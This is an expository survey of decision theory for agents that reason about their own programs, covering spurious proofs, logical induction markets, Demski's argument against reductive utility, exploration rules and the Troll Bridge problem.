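According to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, spurious proofs arise because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals. A material implication is true whenever its first part is false, so it misleads an agent about acts the agent will not perform. On this view, it is not especially hard to invent a formal system without this particular bug. But the diagnosis does not supply the counterfactual "if". Using conditional probability instead of material implication is not enough, because it still misleads the agent that fears cosmic rays.

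Taylor has also suggested that the trouble comes from describing the agent's place in nature badly. In *subjective implication decision theory*, the agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, C, so that whatever it does, C does. It also knows that the bill C picks up determines its reward. It can therefore infer:

- If I take the five, C takes the five, and I get 5.
- If I take the ten, C takes the ten, and I get 10.

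These beliefs come from the description of the situation, and the agent can hold them even about an act it will not perform. It chooses the policy that it believes implies the highest reward. If a second computer is an exact duplicate of C, the agent also infers that the duplicate will do whatever C does, so it cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma. By similar reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It never has to imagine a computation returning a different result, because it treats itself as something that runs on C, not as the computation C carries out.

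This gives the right answer as long as the agent has no further beliefs. But if it also knows C's program and works out that C will take the five, its beliefs imply that it will not take the ten, and "if I take the ten, I get 0" follows as easily as before. Taylor later acknowledged that the theory is very similar to proof-based decision theory, and that it runs into spurious counterfactuals by default but can avoid them by playing chicken.

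Generalizing from his result, Benson-Tilsen suggests that logically omniscient agents may have to cripple their self-knowledge, and that the same difficulty arises when they use probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to perform any act with probability 0, but this may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal. He sees this as a reason to study agents that have not yet worked out everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent could be unsure what its own program returns without having to cripple its self-knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant warn that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the problem, because a limited agent may still work out its own act before it finishes choosing.

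## Probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved

An agent that has not yet worked out what its own program returns needs a probability for each possible answer. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it describes agents who have already finished all such work. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the gap with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may be unsure of its output because she doesn't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss she didn't see. She may also know the input and still be unsure, because the program reports whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even and she hasn't had time to calculate it. She can resolve this second kind of uncertainty by calculation alone, without the new observation she would need to learn the result of the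 coin toss.

### Why probability theory requires logical omniscience

By the axioms of probability, if A implies B, then P(A) can't be greater than P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then it is a 7 in every possible world, so every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore also be certain that the digit is a 7. The same argument applies to every mathematical truth.

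A common defence of the axioms also requires logical omniscience. Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent whose probabilities violate the axioms will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. But suppose she gives probability 0.1 to the digit being a 3, and will pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can't lose, because he can sell her the bet only if the digit isn't a 3. Eells pointed out in 1990 that an agent can rule out such losses only by being logically omniscient. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has the same problem, because in its usual systems an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) recounts that Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in epistemic logic in 1962.

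In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, which are elements of an algebra. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so the agent can't give them different probabilities or desirabilities.

Consider an agent that can take ten dollars or five. It is certain of its program, its input, and the reliability of its hardware. If the program in fact returns "ten", its attitudes must be as follows:

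| Sentence | Element of the algebra | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My program returns ten" | T, true in every possible world | 1 | 10 |
| "My program returns five" | F, true in none | 0 | none |

The algebra contains no alternative to the act the agent will perform, so any other act is impossible from the start. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent had to search for a proof before its other act became impossible.

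Such an agent would also never have a reason to calculate anything. Suppose an agent can bet a dollar at even odds on whether a digit of pi is even, and can pay a cent to calculate the digit first. If it gives "even" a probability of 0.5, it should pay, because the calculation turns a bet with an expected gain of zero into a certain gain of a dollar. A logically omniscient agent already knows the digit, so it would waste the cent by paying for the calculation. Savage himself asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking.

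### Why no program can meet the requirement

One might treat logical omniscience as an ideal that a good program could reach with enough time. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute such probabilities, even for statements about whole numbers. They consider functions that give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and add the probabilities of any two statements that are provably incompatible. In outline, their proof runs as follows:

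1. Suppose a program could compute such a function to any desired accuracy.
2. List all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order. At each step, accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that leaves everything accepted so far with a positive joint probability.
3. At least one of the two always does, and the program can find it by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0.
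4. An inconsistent set of sentences has probability 0, so the accepted sentences are consistent. They include every theorem and settle every question.
5. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, so the program in step 1 can't exist.

Some functions of this kind are *limit-computable*, however. For each sentence, a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probability. The program never shows how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such a program useless for finite reasoners. They contrast it with statistical methods that are also guaranteed to work only in the limit, but whose rate of error reduction statisticians often know.

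Haim Gaifman proposed a stronger requirement in 1964, that as an agent considers more and more cases of a general statement, its probability that all of them are true should approach its probability for the general statement. This seems to be what learning from examples means. But if the agent also gives every theorem probability 1, then every true sentence of arithmetic must have probability 1 and every false one 0. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

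### Attempts to relax the requirement

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. He allowed an agent's probabilities to change through thinking alone and proposed a weaker form of coherence for agents that had not finished thinking. In chess, for example, the rules already determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player's probability that White can do so changes as she analyses the position.

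Ian Hacking developed a similar idea in 1967. On his account, P(A) may exceed P(B) even if A implies B, as long as the agent has not yet discovered the implication. This describes people realistically, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain which probabilities the agent should have before discovering the implication. For example, an agent who for no reason gives probability 0.99 to a distant digit of pi being a 9 breaks no rule until someone calculates the digit.

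Daniel Garber took up a related puzzle in 1983. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity implied the shift, physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. But they already gave the shift probability 1, so conditioning on it could not change any of their probabilities. Garber suggested that they had learned a logical fact, namely that general relativity implies the shift.

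Suppose, for example, that a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 0.2. She thinks that the theory would imply the shift with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Learning that it does imply the shift raises her probability for the theory to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43.

To allow for this, Garber treated "A implies B" as a new basic sentence, which could have a probability between 0 and 1. He required only that an agent certain of both A and "A implies B" also be certain of B. His agents still had to recognize every relation that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", and the theory did not determine how probable an undiscovered implication should be. Mercier and colleagues suggest a similar condition as a middle way between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic altogether, but they leave building a computable theory around it to later work.

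Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a proposal for agents with limited resources. He required their probabilities to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences and deductions, which could vary with the context. Such agents can meet this requirement, but coherence within a small set places almost no constraint on the probability of an isolated, hard statement.

Others kept full coherence as a goal for the program to approach. A coherent set of probabilities for sentences amounts to a distribution over complete theories, each of which proves or refutes every sentence in the language. In 2012 Demski described a procedure that defines one such distribution. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it. A program can approximate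 these probabilities in the limit but cannot compute them exactly. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues proposed a distribution that also satisfied Gaifman's condition about general statements. Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no program can approximate that distribution, even in the limit.

Convergence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A program could give every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it, and then switch to 1. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but its probabilities would be no help before there was a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who gives probability 1 both to the claim that a program returns 0 and to the claim that it returns 1, until the reasoner finishes running the program. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that at most one of these claims can be true.

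### A market in mathematical statements

De Finetti required that no bookmaker, however knowledgeable, be able to take the agent's money. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement so that only bookmakers with limited computing power must be unable to keep taking the agent's money indefinitely. Their theory, *logical induction*, has three components.

The *deductive process* is a slow, reliable source of theorems. Each day, meaning each stage of computation, it adds a finite number of theorems to its list of proved sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

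The *market* gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 on each day. One share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as the reasoner's probability. The market prices sentences rather than propositions, so "1 + 1 is even" and a version with hundreds of ones can have different prices if the reasoner hasn't counted the ones.

*Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares at the day's prices. The number of steps a trader takes to choose its strategy for day n must be at most some fixed power of n, multiplied by a constant. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. One day's trades might look like this:

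| Sentence | Price | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | Sell 3 shares |
| A popular conjecture | $0.98 | Sell 1 share |

The trader pays 4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.98 = $2.47. Its shares are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader profits either way.

The theory values shares in unsettled sentences by using *worlds*, which are assignments of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything proved so far. A world may contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. A trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount in any such world, but its possible gains grow without limit.

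Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. It gains 50 cents on every later day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the deductive process has proved "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure provability, so an unprovable sentence and its unprovable negation would both be worthless. Valuing shares by worlds keeps the sum of the two prices close to $1. *Market Logic I* adds that the prices come to resemble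 classical probabilities only because the worlds obey classical logic.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The proof describes an algorithm that calculates each day's prices by simulating the traders:

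1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and let trader number k start trading on day k.
2. For each whole number b, make a copy of each trader with a budget of b dollars. Scale down the copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in some world that is still possible.
3. Combine all these copies into one large trader. Multiply the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so that the total stays finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
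4. Choose the prices for day n so that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day in any world.

The combined trader's total gains are then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. It therefore can't exploit the market, so no trader on the list can either.

Step 4 seems circular, because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. The algorithm handles this with an adjustment rule:

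new price = old price + number of shares the combined trader would buy at the old prices,

where selling counts as buying a negative number, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. Traders have to respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price can't make them switch suddenly from buying to selling. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there is then a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

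For example, suppose that only two traders trade on a sentence, whose price is p. One buys 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and the other buys 0.3 − p. Their combined demand is 0.6 − 4p, which is zero when p = 0.15. This price is closer to 0.1 than to 0.3 because the first trader bets more heavily. A trader that keeps losing reaches its budget limit and has less effect on later prices.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues that the prices of any logical inductor, not just one example built from a market, can be represented as those of a market in which buyers and sellers balance. Given prices that nobody can exploit, we can add a trader who takes the opposite side of every trade. The other traders' gains are limited, so this trader's losses are too, and it never runs out of money.

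### A distant digit of pi

In *Stuff That's Happened*, Scott Aaronson described the framework as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures" and gave the example of a digit of pi too distant to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues work out a similar case. Their nth sentence is "the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each sentence is short and is either true or false, but calculating the digit takes far longer than n days.

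Suppose no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these positions in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling one share in each sentence, since the shares would pay out only about 10 cents each on average. If it stayed near 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying.

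The 10 cents reflects what efficient traders can predict. If they could quickly find out only whether each digit was odd, the price would approach 20 cents where the digit is odd and zero where it is even. Once the deductive process has calculated a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $1 or zero.

### What logical inductors learn

The properties of logical inductors all follow from the logical induction criterion, usually because some trader could make unlimited profit from a market that lacked them.

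The price of every sentence settles to a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms leave open. The price of one of these open sentences can't fall to 0, because a trader could exploit the fall. Starting with a dollar, the trader could spend 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on, buying at least one share each time. If the price fell to 0, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for no more than a dollar, and there would always be a world in which each share was worth a dollar.

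**Early recognition of patterns.** Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" can be proved only by running the program, which might take 2ⁿ days. For large n, a logical inductor prices the nth sentence close to $1 by day n. If the price stayed below 99 cents too often, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying shares and waiting for the proofs. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims before he could prove them, after checking enough of the earlier ones.

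Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences before they learn which of them are true. For example, the prices for the slow program's three possible outputs eventually add up to about $1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices in each group eventually add up to about $3.

**Calibration.** Of the sentences that the market prices at about 80 cents, about 80% are true in the long run, if the proportion converges. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but the market may look badly calibrated in between. For example, suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each group are either all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of pi is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for every sentence, but a billion sentences in a row may turn out to be true.

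If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor based on it assigns a probability that approaches 1, as n grows, to the statement that no proof of a contradiction has 10ⁿ characters or fewer. The same holds for any other length that a program can calculate from n. But the probability it assigns to the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms can't prove that statement.

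### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A program computes the prices, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Let the nth sentence state that the price of some other sentence on day n is between 60 and 70 cents. For large n, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n is near $1 if the sentence is true by a clear margin, and near $0 if it is false by a clear margin.

This kind of self-knowledge seems to lead to paradox. The kind of self-reference used in the proof of Löb's theorem makes it possible to write, for each day n, a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing, so no price gives the sentence a probability that matches its truth value.

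The price of this sentence on day n nevertheless tends to 80 cents:

- Suppose it were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could gain at least 21 cents on each share it bought.
- Suppose it were 81 cents or more on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could keep at least 81 cents for each share it sold.
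- From some day onwards, the price therefore stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

A trader that could tell whether the price was just above or just below 80 cents would still profit. But traders must respond continuously to prices, so they can't act on an arbitrarily small difference. The price stays so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on, and the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%. The same reasoning works for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking someone how likely it is that, when a friend scans her brain at ten tomorrow morning, she will be giving this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives her reason to doubt it, and vice versa, so her probability should end up very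 close to 80%.

A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence today comes to match the probability it expects to give that sentence on any given later day, so it does not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Even if it now gives a sentence a probability of 30%, its probability for that sentence conditional on later giving it more than 95% is at least about 95%.

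This trust does not extend to paradoxes. For example, a sentence might state that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. If the inductor supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence would then be false. If it supposes that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives a probability of about 50%. The theorem about trust uses conditions that change gradually with the price, as the traders' strategies do, so it doesn't require the inductor to defer to a future belief it can already identify as wrong.

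### What the theory does not guarantee

These theorems hold only in the limit or from some unspecified day onwards, and there are no useful bounds on how long that takes. A market that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if every price on the 23rd day were changed to 0. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the price of a particular sentence on a particular day is reasonable, so an agent that has to decide today can't be sure that its market's prices already reflect the relevant pattern.

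The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it simulates ever more traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm can't direct its computation to the one calculation that a decision depends on, so it leaves Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes unanswered.

Logical induction's limiting prices are the kind of limit-computable probabilities that Mercier and colleagues consider useless to finite reasoners. Logical induction partly meets their objection because it also constrains the prices on the way to the limit, for every pattern that a program can write down efficiently. But their complaint about unknown rates of convergence still applies. Logical inductors also cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition about general statements, because no computable method can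 satisfy it and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

Before the market has learned that "A and B" cannot be more probable than B, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1. With this definition, conditioning a logical inductor on B produces a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. If the axioms refute B, however, the new axioms are inconsistent, and the theorems give no useful guarantees about the result. This affects any decision rule that conditions on an act the agent's program will not produce.

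### Desirability without full coherence

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski combines logical induction with Jeffrey's view of value. He argues against *reductive utility*, his term for the view that an agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Jeffrey's agent instead evaluates the events it can think about, and it can have beliefs about tables as directly as about quarks. It never has to evaluate a complete world, because its events form an atomless algebra, which contains no complete worlds.

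Demski's main example is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a full history of the world, because if the agent never pushes the button, the program would have to check infinitely many days before returning −10.

An agent that evaluates events has no such difficulty. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to never pushing the button, 0.25 to pushing it on the first day, 0.125 to the second day, and so on. Each day without a push changes its expectations by ordinary conditioning:

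| Days without a push | Probability of never pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −7.8 |

The agent can calculate every number in the table without knowing whether it will ever push the button. Pushing the button is worth 10, so the agent pushes it at once.

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms still require the agent's evaluations to be fully coherent, which again takes logical omniscience. Demski proposes to replace this requirement with the one from logical induction, which lets the agent revise its expectations however it likes as long as nobody can exploit them too easily. Utility then becomes a quantity whose value the agent may be logically uncertain about, rather than a function it has to compute.

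Logical induction can assign an expected value to a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long calculation. The market prices the sentences "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/4", "X is greater than 1/2" and "X is greater than 3/4", and the expected value of X is roughly the average of the four prices. If the prices are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value is about 0.6. Using more sentences gives a more precise value.

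Demski leaves the technical details open, but desirability might work as follows. Jeffrey's desirability of A is v(A)/P(A). In the market, the price of A would replace P(A), and the expected value of a quantity that equals the agent's utility if A is true and 0 otherwise would replace v(A). Because these values are assigned to sentences, two equivalent sentences can have different desirabilities until the market's prices reflect their equivalence. For example, "my program returns five" can have a positive price and a desirability while the agent is still working out that its program returns ten. The agent can then evaluate an alternative that the fully coherent algebra did not contain.

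Demski acknowledges that the proposal has a drawback. Suppose delaying the push has a real benefit, so that waiting one more day always looks slightly better. An agent based on logical induction could then wait forever, while always assigning a substantial probability to eventually pushing the button. Its belief would be false, but no finite number of days would refute it, and logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle.

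A review published with *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that Demski's case is incomplete. It says that to replace utility functions, he would need to specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and prove that the resulting agents behave well. The reviewer agrees that an agent should not have to state its goals in terms of fundamental physics, but thinks other theories can avoid this requirement while keeping utility functions.

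The reviewer also doubts that evaluating events makes uncomputable preferences manageable. Suppose a program is chosen at random, and someone pushes the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of a push on any given day is computable, since one can run for n steps every program short enough to matter. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The table above was easy to calculate only because it started from a convenient set of probabilities. A logical inductor could still post a price each day for an eventual push, but that price would not be guaranteed to be close to the constant on any particular day.

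## Choosing while uncertain about the results of one's own reasoning

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements an agent has not yet proved, including statements about what the agent's own program will return. The agent still needs a rule for turning those probabilities into a choice. The simplest rule is to apply evidential decision theory (EDT) to them.

### Acting on a logical inductor's prices

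Suppose an agent faces a similar problem every day. On day n, it runs the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues for n steps and chooses

arg max Eₙ(U | the agent does a), where a ranges over the available acts.

U is the agent's utility that day, and Eₙ is the expected value that the day's prices imply.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent using this rule can take the five forever. Imagine a trader who starts with nearly all the money in the market and makes *conditional bets*, which return the stake if their condition turns out to be false. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten, and has enough money to hold the prices at those values. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. The trader was right about the five and gets the stake back on the ten, so it can make the same bets the next day. Traders who value the ten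 correctly have too little money to move the price, and they never profit, because their bets on the ten are always refunded. No trader exploits this market, so it is a logical inductor. The failure doesn't involve Löb's theorem. The agent keeps its false belief about the ten because it never takes the ten.

Exploration provides the test. The agent chooses a small number ε and follows these steps:

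1. If the price of "I take the five" is below ε, take the five.
2. If the price of "I take the ten" is below ε, take the ten.
3. Otherwise, take the act with the higher expected utility.

Let ε be 0.01. If traders became nearly certain that the agent would take the five, the price of "I take the ten" would fall below 1 cent, and the agent would take the ten. That price therefore hovers around 1 cent, just as the price of the self-referential sentence hovered around 80 cents, and no efficient trader can predict the days on which the agent explores. On roughly one day in a hundred, the agent takes the ten and gets $10, and the rich trader has to pay. If the trader starts with $500 and loses $10 each time, the money runs out after 50 such days, which takes about 5,000 days. After that, the better-informed traders set the price, and the agent takes the ten except when it explores.

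Forced exploration can be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If it has a 1% chance of pressing the button each day, it has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 days.

A smaller ε delays the disaster but makes the agent's estimates worse, because an act's expected utility is a ratio whose denominator is the act's price. Suppose the ten is worth 1 and the five is worth 0.5. If the price of taking the ten is 0.01, the numerator should also be 0.01. If the market puts the numerator at 0.004 instead, the ten appears to be worth only 0.4, and the agent takes the five. For an act with a price of 0.99, an error of the same size would change the estimate by less than 0.01.

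### Evidential and causal versions

A causal version of the rule conditions on the agent doing a while exploring, instead of on its doing a for any reason. The idea comes from randomized trials. If the agent picks an act at random, the act should not be evidence about its causes. The two versions use the same data about any act that the agent performs only while exploring, so they can differ only about the act it normally performs.

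The two versions therefore agree more often than EDT and CDT are supposed to. Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor who consults the same market as the agent. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box with probability p, where p is the market's price for "the agent takes one box". The agent can also see p, so the expected values are

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

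Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Even the evidential version learns this and takes both except when it explores, so p falls to about 0.01 and the agent gets about $11,000 a day. If it took one box except when exploring, it would get about $990,000 a day. As in the tickle defence, an agent that already knows its own inclinations learns nothing more about the forecast from its act. If the predictor correctly predicts even exploratory acts, the million is there whenever the agent takes one box, and both versions learn to take one box.

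Exploration also undermines cooperation with an opponent who tries to copy the agent but can't foresee when it will explore. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, an agent that normally cooperates gets 2. If it defects as an experiment, the opponent still cooperates and the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. Experimental cooperation now earns 0, so the agent doesn't return to cooperating. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this mistake with the security guard.

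The causal version can also fail where CDT should succeed. Suppose a disaster strikes on 10% of days and costs the agent 2. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's acts sends a letter demanding a payment of 1 only if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster is coming, or the agent would pay. Paying does not prevent the disaster, so CDT recommends refusing. But when the agent answers a letter by exploring, it pays only on days without a disaster and refuses only on days with one. Acting at random breaks the link between an act and its causes, but this correlation remains because the blackmailer can foresee even random acts. The causal version therefore scores paying at −1 and refusing at −2, so the agent pays. An agent that always pays loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 a day on average, while one that always refuses loses 0.2.

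### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both keep an agent uncertain about its own choice. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which these safeguards mislead the agent.

An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying off the bridge 0. In the first version, the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic about what each act leads to and performs the act with the highest proven utility. It stays off the bridge unless it can prove that crossing is better. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

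Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can prove B as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to something better, such as 10.
3. Since it can't get both 10 and −10, the two proofs together prove that it does not cross.
4. But it does cross, and the formal system can prove this by tracing the agent's program. The system is therefore inconsistent.
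5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Hence, if B is provable, B is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves B.

The agent also proves that staying off the bridge leads to 0, so it doesn't cross. In effect, it has concluded that it would cross only if its own reasoning were unsound.

This agent's decision to stay is not surprising. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that needs a proof of safety will never get one. Demski is troubled instead by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure.

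B is also provable in the second version, where the agent weighs probabilities and might be expected to take the risk. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if its credence in crossing is 0, stays if its credence in staying is 0, and otherwise picks the act with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The first clause is a chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it. Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. If its credence in crossing were above 0, it would expect −10 from crossing and would stay. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. B therefore follows from the assumption that B is provable, and by Löb's theorem B is provable.

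An agent that was 99.9% confident in its logic and weighed the risk would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−10) = 9.98. This agent values crossing at −10 because it is certain that an explosion would follow. For the same reason, it would stay even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

Researchers have often used probabilities to avoid difficulties with Löb's theorem. For example, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and its agents maximize expected utility instead of having to prove that their acts are good. Using probabilities isn't enough in the Troll Bridge problem.

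The argument also applies to an agent with limited computing power, as long as the agent accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem holds for limited reasoners. Exploration doesn't help either if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski states without proof that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof against crossing and stop.

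Some exploring agents learn only from rewards, without logical reasoning. The troll can keep such an agent off the bridge by punishing its exploratory crossings, but only if the agent starts out pessimistic about crossing. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses deliberately from the first day and never finds a reason to stop. The agents in Troll Bridge don't cross, whatever they believed at the start.

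### Whether staying put is a mistake

A reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

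Demski replied that the reasoning is neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. He compared it to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it bad. Otherwise, she may reject a winning move through circular reasoning, avoiding it only because it looks insane when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

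The defence is more convincing for the agent that acts only on proof than for the one that weighs probabilities. The first has an independent reason to stay, since it can't prove the bridge safe. The second lacks that reason and could accept a small risk of unsoundness in return for a likely gain, but its argument for staying doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Demski also objects that the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He regards the problem as a better version of the smoking lesion, because the agent treats crossing as evidence of an internal fault that crossing does not cause.

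The chicken rule is hard to give up because without it the agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls. Making the agent slower to accept proofs can block the argument, but Demski finds this unprincipled because an agent that takes proofs less seriously is easier to exploit in bets.

Demski's own proposal separates two quantities that EDT treats as one. The agent has a *conditional expectation* for crossing, which must be consistent with its proofs, and a *counterfactual expectation*, which it uses to choose and which need not be consistent with them. Suppose both are 10. When the agent supposes in step 1 of the argument that B is provable, the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can remain at 10. The agent would still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would not blow up the bridge.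 B would then be false even though it was provable, so the agent can no longer show that B is true if provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of B, the conditional expectation never drops, and the two quantities remain equal in practice. Demski wants them to be equal because he argues that anyone can make a Dutch book against an agent for which they differ.

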